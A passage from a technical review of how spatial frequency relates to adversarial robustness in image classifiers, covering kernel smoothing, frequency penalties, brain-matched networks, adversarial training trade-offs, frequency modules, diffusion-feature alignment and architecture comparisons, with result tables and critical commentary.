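A filter can also go inside the network. By the convolution theorem, a first-layer kernel that has little high-frequency content passes on little of the image's fine detail. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed the first-layer kernels of finished CIFAR-10 networks, without any retraining, by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours:

new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + ρ · (sum of the eight weights around wᵢⱼ).

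Beyond the edge of the kernel, the missing neighbours take the value of the nearest edge weight.

A one-row kernel in which each weight has two neighbours shows the effect. The high-pass kernel (−1, 2, −1) is multiplied by (1 − ρ), so it vanishes at ρ = 1. At the same ρ, the low-pass kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 becomes (1, 1, 1), which multiplies a constant row by 3 and the highest-frequency wave by −1. That wave therefore still gets through, at a third of the constant row's strength.

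| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard, ρ = 0.25 | 74.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Standard, ρ = 0.5 | 67.4% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Standard, ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

At a budget of 0.03, the strongest smoothing raised robust accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 22.5 points. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 40 points and lowered clean accuracy by 15. Smoothing probably lowers clean accuracy partly because the later layers receive signals unlike those they were trained on.

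Wang and colleagues point out that at an attack strength of 0.09 the smoothed standard network beats the adversarially trained one. However, both score below 10%, the accuracy that always predicting the same class would achieve on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

The 8.6% may also be too high. When the budget triples, the smoothed network's accuracy barely falls, which can mean that PGD is no longer finding good directions. At ρ = 1, smoothing can multiply a kernel's response to flat areas by up to nine. This could make the network extremely confident, and Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail on such networks. Wang and colleagues did not check the result with AutoAttack.

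They also found that adversarially trained networks have visibly smoother first-layer kernels, but note that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust. One reason, according to Krishnamachari and colleagues, is that later layers can undo the smoothing.

### Penalising sensitivity to high frequencies

To avoid this problem, Krishnamachari and colleagues act on the whole network at once. Their training loss is

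ordinary loss + λ · (share of the input gradient's power above N/6 cycles),

where N is the width of the image in pixels, so the limit is about 5 cycles for CIFAR-10. The images keep all their fine detail, but the network learns to respond less to it.

With the penalty at λ = 0.5, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 78.3% of CIFAR-10 images filtered to contain only waves within a radius of 5, compared with 18.6% after standard training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. When the noise was a single wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4, average accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.5%. A version of the penalty that favoured the middle frequencies reached 54.3% under noise and 90.6% on clean images, so pushing the network towards the lowest frequencies was not the best choice even for random noise.

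On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, a stronger low-frequency penalty reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also raised accuracy on images with fog (from 44.6% to 46.7%) and reduced contrast (from 40.9% to 46.6%), the two corruptions on which a low-pass filter lowered accuracy. A network that still receives fine detail may be able to use it when the low frequencies are damaged.

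Krishnamachari and colleagues do not report accuracy under PGD, but they found that PGD perturbations concentrated in the frequencies the penalty steered a network towards, such as middle frequencies. The penalty limits only the high frequencies' share of the gradient, so a network can satisfy it by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies, which would make it easier to attack.

### Low frequencies in robust networks

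The case for suppressing high frequencies also rests on networks that became robust in other ways. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, began with two networks trained both to classify images and to imitate an animal's brain. One, a ResNet-18, classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images and also had to treat two pictures as similar if they produced similar activity in the primary visual cortex of mice. The other, a VGG-19, also had to predict the responses of neurons in the same area in monkeys.

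The mouse-trained and monkey-trained networks both became somewhat more robust. The perturbation size at which half of the attacks succeeded rose from 1.25/255 to 2.89/255 for the mouse-trained network and from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255 for the monkey-trained one. These attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy.

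To find out which frequencies the networks relied on, Li and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and recorded the network's label. They then moved the cutoff between the two until both images' labels were equally likely. This cutoff fell from about 8 cycles per image in the standard network to 6 in the mouse-trained one, so the mouse-trained network needed fewer low frequencies to recognise the image that supplied them. The frequency below which half of the attack's energy lies also fell, from about 14 cycles per image to 10. Both shifts were smaller in the monkey-trained network, and the shift in attack energy was slight.

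This difference may arise because mouse neurons prefer lower frequencies than monkey neurons, about 2.7 cycles per image compared with about 16, given the size at which each animal saw the pictures. The monkey-trained network still tolerated perturbations a third larger than its standard counterpart, with little change in frequency. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned robust features that are not low-frequency.

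In public CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks or common corruptions, too, the smallest successful perturbations were larger when their frequencies were lower. To test whether low frequencies cause the robustness, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a fixed Gaussian blur applied to its input. The blur had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, leaves about 6% of one with 8 cycles, and removes almost all of the highest frequencies. They trained a second network with a filter that kept only the 512 strongest of 3,072 principal components. Both networks had about 90% clean accuracy.

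The attacks passed through these layers, so the results do not depend on the attacker being unaware of them. Li and colleagues conclude that blurring defends against both attacks and corruptions, on par with other robust methods. But some networks in that comparison were trained only for corruptions, and they measured the smallest successful perturbation, not accuracy at the standard budget. Too much blurring also made the networks worse on corrupted images. On ImageNet, frequency preference predicted robustness to corruptions less well, and two adversarially trained networks did worse than the standard one despite preferring lower frequencies.

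### The human channel

People are robust to these attacks, but they do not mainly use the lowest frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people to sort greyscale ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. They added noise in one of seven one-octave frequency bands (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and measured how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. Noise was most harmful in a one-octave band at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image and had little effect elsewhere. This "human channel" is about as narrow as the one people use to identify letters.

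In the same test, 76 networks had bands ranging from 2.3 octaves wide (a vision transformer) to almost 6 (an adversarially trained ResNet-50). Noise at frequencies that people can ignore therefore disturbs the networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust.

Subramanian and colleagues' own data on adversarial robustness point the other way. Among versions of one ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, the more robust networks had wider bands and were more sensitive to noise at the peak. The width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under PGD. But there were only ten networks, one for each level of training, and three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation among them by chance. Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether the band's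 properties affect robustness at all.

### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both ideas by intervention. They started with networks from earlier work whose final features had to match brain-scan measurements of activity in one of seven areas of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to areas later in the brain's processing sequence were more robust. Networks matched to random signals, or to the brain's responses to the wrong pictures, did not show this benefit.

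For each network, they measured how the energy of successful PGD perturbations was divided among six frequency bands. They call this "reliance", although it is closer to a measure of sensitivity, since nothing is removed from the image. They then compared the change in each band's share with the gain in robustness, relative to an ordinary network. Four bands had notable rank correlations:

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
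|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation with the human channel is almost perfect, but it comes from only ten networks. The bands are also not independent, because their shares of the energy add up to 100%. When the top band's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise.

To find out whether the shift in frequency produces the robustness, Shao, Ren and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and altered some of the training images by phase scrambling. This keeps the strength of every wave but moves the peaks and troughs of unwanted waves to random positions. For a wave with phase φ and a random phase φᵣ, the new phase is

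φ′ = angle of [ M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ) ],

where M is 1 for frequencies to be kept intact and 0 for those to be scrambled. The scrambled bands keep all their energy but no longer contain usable shapes or textures, so the network learns to ignore them. Test images were never altered.

Besides the human channel and the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, the researchers used two gentler low-pass masks that left part of the human channel intact. One matched the blur of Li and colleagues, and the other mixed several widths of blur. In most versions, the weak treatment altered 30% of the training images and the strong one 50%. The strong mixed version altered more, since its listed probabilities add up to 80%.

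Each version was trained five times and tested with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The overall score was the area under the accuracy curve.

| Frequencies left intact in altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Clearly lower, and lower still with the strong treatment |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
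| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except below 3.5 cycles | Lower, by a larger amount |

The treatment worked as intended, since attacks on each network shifted towards the frequencies that training had left intact. But the networks steered to the human channel were easier to attack than ordinary ones. The combined version, which came closest to the frequency profile of the brain-matched networks, was also less robust than ordinarily trained networks.

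Steering networks towards low frequencies made them more robust, but far less than it should have if low frequencies were the main cause of robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues trained these networks with nearly the same recipe as the brain-matched ones. The attack spectrum of the network steered to frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far as in the brain-matched networks, yet this network was no more robust than any of them. With the mixed low-pass mask, the shift was up to four times as large, but the resulting network was only as robust as a network matched to the lateral occipital area, and that network's low-frequency share had hardly changed.

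Filtering the training images did not improve robustness, and it changed the attack spectrum less precisely than scrambling frequency components did. Filtering removes certain cues but does not discourage the network from relying on them when they reappear in ordinary images, whereas scrambling does.

### Cause and correlation

The brain-matched networks use more low-frequency and human-channel information and are more robust, but steering networks directly to use more of that information does not reproduce the robustness. The most likely explanation is that matching the brain changes something else, which then affects both information use and robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues compared each network's arrangement of 1,000 images with the brain's. The steered networks were hardly closer to the brain's arrangement than ordinary networks, while the brain-matched networks were much closer in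 the early and middle visual areas.

A frequency band is also a coarse description of what a network has learned. In a 224 × 224 image, the human channel contains roughly 7,400 Fourier components, and steering a network to this band does not identify which combinations of them are reliable. In the linear model, moving weight from a useful component to a useless one of the same frequency makes the classifier less accurate and less robust without changing the spectrum.

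The experiment is weaker evidence that the human channel itself is harmful. To steer a network towards that band, the researchers had to scramble the low frequencies in the same images. This scrambling did the most damage when they tested it separately, so it may explain the loss of robustness. The combined version has the same problem, since about half of its altered images had scrambled low frequencies.

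The results also come from one small CNN, trained on 50 classes and tested with PGD but not AutoAttack, so small differences between low-frequency versions could change under a stronger test. The experiment changed only the training images. Shao, Ren and colleagues accept that a limit built into the network, such as the fixed blur layer of Li and colleagues, might work better, but such a layer changes the gradients used for both training and attack, which makes it hard to attribute any gain to frequency alone.

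They propose an alternative cause: the way a network arranges its classes. Their earlier work found that brain-matched networks group images of the same class more compactly and separate the classes more cleanly, and that imposing only the coarse outline of the brain's arrangement gave a similar pattern of robustness. Broad shapes differ reliably between classes and change little within them, so a network that separates its classes well would use lower frequencies as a by-product.

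## What adversarial training does to frequency use and clean accuracy

Adversarial training changes which frequencies a network uses, although nobody specifies them in advance. A pattern that the attack can overwrite is poor evidence of an attacked image's class, so the network learns to give it less weight. The network then also relies less on that pattern in clean images, where it is still good evidence.

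### How the weight on a faint feature falls

The earlier linear classifier with a strong and a faint feature shows how this happens. With the most accurate weights, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 makes the faint feature point to the wrong class, so training on attacked images lowers that feature's weight.

As the weight falls, the attacker gains less from this feature and spends more of the budget on the other. If the faint feature has w times the weight of the strong one, the best attack shifts it by

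0.2 · w / √(1 + w²).

At w = 0.55, the most robust weight, the shift is 0.096. The feature then averages almost zero on attacked images, so further training changes the weight little. The feature is still as reliable on clean images as before, but the classifier hardly uses it, so clean accuracy falls from 99.5% to about 96%.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can weaken the faint feature but can't reverse it. The most robust weight is then about 7.3, and clean accuracy is 99.3%.

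Training on random noise has a similar but weaker effect. Adding noise with standard deviation s to every feature changes the best weights from μ/σ² to μ/(σ² + s²). With s = 0.1, the ratio of the weights falls from 14.4 to about 3, and clean accuracy is 98.2%.

### Better at high frequencies, worse at the lowest

Yin and colleagues compared noise training and adversarial training with standard training on CIFAR-10, using the same CNN, a Wide ResNet-28-10. Their Fourier heat maps show that both methods made the network far more robust to perturbations at higher frequencies and slightly less robust to those at the lowest.

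A second test used random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 8, confined to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better.

The same pattern appears in part on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five levels of severity:

| Test images | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
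|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training did the clearest harm on fog, lowering accuracy by 17 points on foggy images compared with 9 points on clean ones. The evidence on contrast is more mixed. Yin and colleagues quote an earlier result by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' own experiment, the average loss on contrast was only 5 points, less than the loss on clean images. The two experiments must have used different networks, since Ford's standard network was more accurate at the most severe contrast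 level than Yin's was on average.

Adversarial training also looks worse on mean corruption error, another common measure, than on the average over all corruptions. Mean corruption error divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averages the ratios. The adversarially trained network scored 108, where the standard network scores 100 and lower is better. Its error was more than double the standard network's on some easy corruptions, such as changes in brightness, where it was 13% rather than 5%.

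Adversarial training also changes the attacks that work. Against the adversarially trained network, PGD perturbations had most of their strength at low frequencies, as ordinary photographs do, instead of being spread evenly over all frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look meaningful to people.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* found a similar shift. Adversarial examples made to attack adversarially trained networks had less high-frequency energy than those made to attack standard networks, but still more than natural images. The study attributes the remaining gap between clean and robust accuracy to low and middle frequencies and recommends that further work focus on them.

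### Training on fog-like noise

The networks became worse at low frequencies, and training on low-frequency disturbances as well did not fix this in the fog-noise experiment in the previous section. Accuracy on foggy images fell at all five severities, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 94.0% to 81.2% at the middle one.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that the noise matches fog only in average strength. The fog in the test images brightens the picture and lowers its contrast, whereas the noise adds random light and dark blotches, so learning to ignore the blotches doesn't teach a network to recognise objects at low contrast.

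Maiya and colleagues take this result to mean that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect against them, and they report the opposite. They restricted the attack in adversarial training to one of four frequency bands, and then to each of 64 single frequencies. The networks resisted attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including low ones. The two sets of results are compatible, because the fog-noise network also became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, even though it did not become better at recognising objects in fog.

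Maiya and colleagues also found that training against middle or high frequencies protected a network over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while training against low frequencies protected it over a narrower range.

### Shifting the training attack from high to low frequencies

Adversarial training normally lets the attack choose its frequencies. To see how this choice affects the trade-off with clean accuracy, Maiya and colleagues controlled it with a weight λ. Each step of the training attack was

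λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high),

where α is the step size, and g_low and g_high are the parts of the loss gradient in the lower and upper half of the 64 frequencies. With λ near 0 the perturbation is mostly high-frequency, and with λ near 1 it is mostly low-frequency. For each dataset they trained ten ResNet-18 networks with different values of λ, using a cheaper form of adversarial training that updates the perturbation and the network from the same gradient calculation.

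On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger λ raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, except that robust accuracy on ImageNet dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute this drop to the training attack, which at that setting barely perturbed the frequencies just above the middle of the range, which matter for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first as λ increased and then collapsed.

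On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, training against high-frequency perturbations reduced clean accuracy the least. Training against the lower half of the spectrum increased robustness more but also reduced clean accuracy more. These results don't fit the rule that a network gains robustness by giving up high frequencies. If that rule held everywhere, training against high-frequency perturbations would have reduced clean accuracy the most. Bai, Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they used adversarial training to improve clean accuracy on ImageNet, since high-frequency perturbations helped and low-frequency ones did not.

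The linear model suggests why the datasets differ. In this model, adversarial training must lower the weights that an attacker would exploit, which reduces accuracy to the extent that those weights were useful. The gradients of the ImageNet networks were strongest at low and middle frequencies, which these networks also need for classification, so reducing their sensitivity there improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, standard networks are more vulnerable at high frequencies, so training against attacks that omit those frequencies leaves weaknesses that an unrestricted attacker can exploit.

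Maiya and colleagues dispute the common claim that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high to low frequencies. The shift did occur on CIFAR-10, where low-frequency attacks became the most successful after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the gradients were already concentrated at lower frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further and improved robustness across the whole spectrum.

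The curves between the two extremes are harder to interpret. At λ = 0.5, the two terms cancel wherever their signs disagree, so many pixels don't move in that step and the training attack may be weaker than at either end. This affects high and low values of λ equally, so it can't explain why the two ends differ. The "low" half also includes many middle frequencies, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very lowest ones.

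Maiya and colleagues divided the perturbation budget unequally among four frequency bands. Favouring the low bands gave results closest to ordinary adversarial training, while giving the high bands more of the budget led to better clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

### Two modules with opposite aims

Some researchers have tried to improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by controlling frequencies inside the network during adversarial training. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) filter the feature maps at the end of each stage of a CNN, and the network learns during training how much detail to keep. Filtering the input would delete fine detail that later layers can't recover.

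Their module takes the Fourier transform of a feature map x, weakens the high frequencies with a Gaussian filter and transforms back, which gives a smooth version x_low. Its output is

a · x_low + (1 − a) · (x − x_low),

where a is a learned weight between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. At a = 0.5 the module treats all frequencies equally, and at a = 1 it is an ordinary blur. It can therefore keep fine detail but never favour it. In a trained WideResNet-34-10, a averaged 0.69 in the first stage and 0.77 in the third. Relative to the lowest frequencies, those far above the cutoff therefore kept about 45% of their strength in the first stage and 30% in the third. The cutoff also falls steadily during training, so the network sees more detail early on than at the end.

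Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, reach the opposite conclusion, that adversarial training makes networks neglect useful high-frequency detail. When they gradually restored the higher frequencies of filtered images, an adversarially trained network's accuracy soon stopped improving. They try to get networks to use this detail again.

Their module follows the first convolution layer. Fixed high-pass filters, which come from methods for detecting hidden messages in images, separate the feature map x into a high-frequency part and the remainder. From these two parts the module computes a map A, with values between 0 and 1, that marks where fine detail matters. A small three-layer network φ then processes the marked features, and the output is

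φ(x ⊙ A) ⊙ A + x ⊙ (1 − A),

where ⊙ again means multiplying element by element. An extra term in the training loss stops A from shrinking to zero, which would switch off the high-frequency branch.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AWP is a stronger form of adversarial training that also trains against the worst small changes to the network's weights.

| Module, network and training | Clean, without module | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
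|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass, ResNet-18, PGD | 85.1% | 82.9% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Low-pass, WideResNet-34-10, PGD | 85.3% | 86.0% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Low-pass, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.6% | 85.2% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| Recalibration, WideResNet-34-10, PGD | 85.2% | 85.9% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Recalibration, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.6% | 85.2% | 53.9% | 54.6% |

The gains under AutoAttack range from 0.4 to 2.1 points, and differences in training can change accuracy by almost as much. Zhang, Weng and colleagues list the low-pass module on the WideResNet at 52.9% under AutoAttack, a point more than Bu and colleagues report for it with PGD training. The recalibration module did better on CIFAR-100, where it raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points with PGD training and 2.7 with AWP, and slightly raised clean accuracy in both cases.

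One module suppresses fine detail and the other is meant to recover it, yet they improve robustness by similar amounts, so the gains alone can't show which diagnosis is right. The papers' further tests are more informative.

Bu and colleagues used a fixed cutoff for their filter in a ResNet-18 and found that lowering it to a quarter reduced clean accuracy from 82.6% to 80.3% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.1%. This measures the trade-off directly within one architecture, and the trade-off is poor, since the model lost about two points of clean accuracy to gain one point of robust accuracy.

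The weight a mattered much less. Fixing a at 1, so that the module only blurred, gave 82.3% clean accuracy and 54.2% accuracy under PGD. Learned weights gave 81.9% and 54.8%. Keeping some fine detail at this point in the network therefore brought no clear gain in clean accuracy, although the expected gain was a reason for not simply filtering the detail out.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the features that A marks as high-frequency, without the extra processing. It reached 76.5% on clean images and 46.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 80.2% and 47.1% for the ordinary network. They take this as evidence that high frequencies contain robust information. But x ⊙ A is the whole feature map x multiplied by the weights A, so it still contains low frequencies. If A were 0.1 everywhere, x ⊙ A would be a fainter copy of x with the same mixture of frequencies. A stricter test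 would remove the low frequencies from x.

### Flattening the spectrum of the images

In *Revisiting Visual Model Robustness*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2023) change the images rather than the network. They argue that photographs contain so little high-frequency energy that networks learn those frequencies badly, which makes the networks sensitive to them. Their method makes each frequency band's share of the power proportional to the logarithm of its original power, which brings the strong and weak bands much closer together.

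Combined with adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7 to 9 points on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy by 4 to 7. These figures are difficult to compare with others because the researchers propose replacing the original dataset with the altered images, and it is unclear from the main text whether the attacker changed ordinary test images or altered ones. The difference matters because the alteration strengthens faint patterns while the attack budget stays at 8/255. In the linear example, enlarging the faint feature was enough to make the classifier robust, even though the feature became no more reliable.

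In a cleaner test, Lin, Gao and colleagues used the altered images only as additional training data, with standard training and ordinary test images. Accuracy under PGD improved considerably at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 2/255, but they acknowledge that larger perturbations remained a problem.

*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) also adjusts the images, using a single 3 × 3 convolution. The method is based on a close match between an image's high-frequency response and the perturbation directions that different networks are all vulnerable to.

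### Features from a diffusion model

Much larger gains have come from additional training data. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can generate new images by starting from noise. With 20 million of these synthetic images, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network of Yin and colleagues had the same architecture and 87.3% clean accuracy, so the gap to their standard network shrinks from 9 points to 4. The newer network also had a different loss function and much longer training, but the comparison still suggests that much of the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training is not an unavoidable result of giving up faint features. With enough examples, a network can probably learn more robust features for recognizing the same classes.

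Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what the diffusion model has learned internally. During training, the classifier receives an attacked image, and a frozen diffusion model receives the clean image with a little random noise. A small additional network translates the classifier's features into the form of the diffusion model's features, and the training loss becomes

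adversarial loss − 1.2 × (cosine similarity between the two sets of features).

The classifier therefore has to extract from the attacked image what the diffusion model extracts from the clean one. The diffusion model is needed only during training, which takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

| Dataset, network and synthetic images | Clean, without alignment | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
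|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.6% | 89.2% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.4% | 93.2% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.4% | 95.1% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 68.3% | 69.9% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million | 74.4% | 76.3% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 4 million | 74.7% | 76.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% |

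The perturbation budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The method raised robust accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points and also raised clean accuracy in every case. On CIFAR-10, the gain was largest without synthetic images, which fits the idea that these images and diffusion features supply some of the same information.

Huang, Chen and Lin chose diffusion features partly because of their frequency profile. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features, attacked it with PGD and computed the spectrum of the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations contained less high-frequency energy than those computed against a standard network, and their spectrum resembled that of perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network. The linear classifier was more robust than a standard network at small perturbation budgets, but it was not competitive with adversarial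 training at larger ones.

Huang, Chen and Lin compared the input gradients of classifiers trained with and without the diffusion features. The features made the gradient smaller overall, with the largest reduction at low frequencies, so the method does not seem to work by restoring high frequencies. An adversarially trained network is most sensitive at low frequencies, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* locates part of the remaining weakness there.

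A control experiment shows that learning from noisy images is not enough to make features a useful target. The researchers trained the diffusion model's encoder as an ordinary classifier on equally noisy images and used its features as the target instead. This classifier was about as accurate as a linear classifier on the diffusion features. But with one million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 62.6% with the classifier's features as the target, compared with 63.4% with no target and 64.1% with diffusion features. The classifier's features also made the network more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

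In this experiment, sensitivity to higher frequencies coincided with a loss of robustness, but the two targets may differ in other ways that matter more. Shao, Ren and colleagues found that filtering training images to push a network towards low frequencies did not make it more robust.

One such difference may be the variety of features. Huang, Chen and Lin counted how many independent directions in a CIFAR-10 network's final features are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The network given ordinary adversarial training needed only 14, while the one trained with diffusion features needed 42. With the same kind of projection on attacked images, robust accuracy peaked at 9 directions for the first network and 22 for the second. The additional features therefore helped on attacked images as well as clean ones.

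## Choosing an architecture for adversarial training

With standard training, plain vision transformers usually resist small perturbations better than hybrids and most CNNs. But a classifier needs adversarial training to withstand attacks with a realistic perturbation budget, and that training changes the ranking.

### Rankings before and after adversarial training

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet networks on a benchmark called ARES-Bench. Among those with standard training, ViT was the most robust to AutoAttack as the budget grew, while Swin lost accuracy quickly. The table gives results after adversarial training at 4/255, measured on 1,000 images. The last two columns give the narrowest low-pass filter through which a network still labels an image correctly, averaged over images. A lower number means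 the network needs less fine detail.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Filter width, standard training | Filter width, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 34.1% | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2% | 56.8% | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Swin-B | 76.6% | 57.3% | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 24.9 | 20.8 |

With adversarial training, ViT-B is at least 7 points behind ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, although all three are almost the same size. Swin-B is the most robust of the three, even though Shao and colleagues found Swin to be among the most fragile designs with standard training.

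Adversarial training made every network less reliant on fine detail, but the remaining differences in filter width are a poor guide to robustness. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B need nearly the same filter width, but their robust accuracies differ by 23 points. ViT-B needs slightly less detail than Swin-B but is less robust. Selecting an architecture by its frequency profile would therefore have led to the wrong choice here.

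Part of ViT's deficit may come from the training recipe. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Swin-S without extra techniques, it reached 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding random distortions, mixup, softened labels and weight averaging during training raised this to 55.6%, with mixup alone accounting for 5.2 points. That gain is about as large as the gap between ViT-B and Swin-B. Liu, Dong and colleagues also based their transformer settings on Swin's recipe, which may suit ViT less well.

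Huang, Chen and Lin got a different ranking when they started ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B from DINOv3 weights and gave both the same adversarial training. ViT-B/16 reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and ConvNeXt-B reached 49.4%. When they added 4 million synthetic images, the two models scored almost the same. Neither architecture is consistently more robust across training recipes.

### Convolutional stems

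The fragility of hybrids with standard training seems a reason to keep convolution out of a transformer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested this under adversarial training by replacing the patch embedding with a convolutional stem. For ViT, the stem has four convolutions, each followed by normalisation and GELU. Each convolution halves the width of the grid, so the attention blocks still receive 14 × 14 positions. ConvNeXt starts with smaller, 4 × 4 pixel patches, so the stem of its smallest version needs only two convolutions. A third design, Isotropic ConvNeXt, has the layout of ViT but uses convolution instead of attention.

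They trained all the networks against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and tested them on 5,000 images with AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The budgets were 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, neither of which was used in training. Both are small in total, since changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,360. But they let the attacker change individual values by more than 4/255. An ℓ1 budget of 75, for example, is enough to turn 75 values from black to white.

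In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the patch embedding and the second is for the stem. The first three networks had 300 passes of adversarial training, and the others had 50.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2 → 72.6% | 44.0 → 48.1% | 37.5 → 50.4% | 15.1 → 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0 → 70.2% | 44.2 → 45.9% | 36.6 → 49.2% | 14.9 → 27.9% |
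| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 → 72.7% | 48.6 → 49.5% | 38.0 → 48.4% | 14.9 → 24.5% |
| ViT-M | 71.7 → 72.4% | 47.2 → 48.8% | 49.0 → 50.6% | 29.2 → 28.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 74.1 → 74.1% | 52.3 → 52.4% | 43.8 → 50.9% | 19.5 → 25.6% |
| ViT-B | 73.3 → 74.4% | 50.0 → 52.6% | 52.1 → 54.4% | 33.1 → 31.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.6 → 75.3% | 54.3 → 54.4% | 48.5 → 50.1% | 23.7 → 24.8% |

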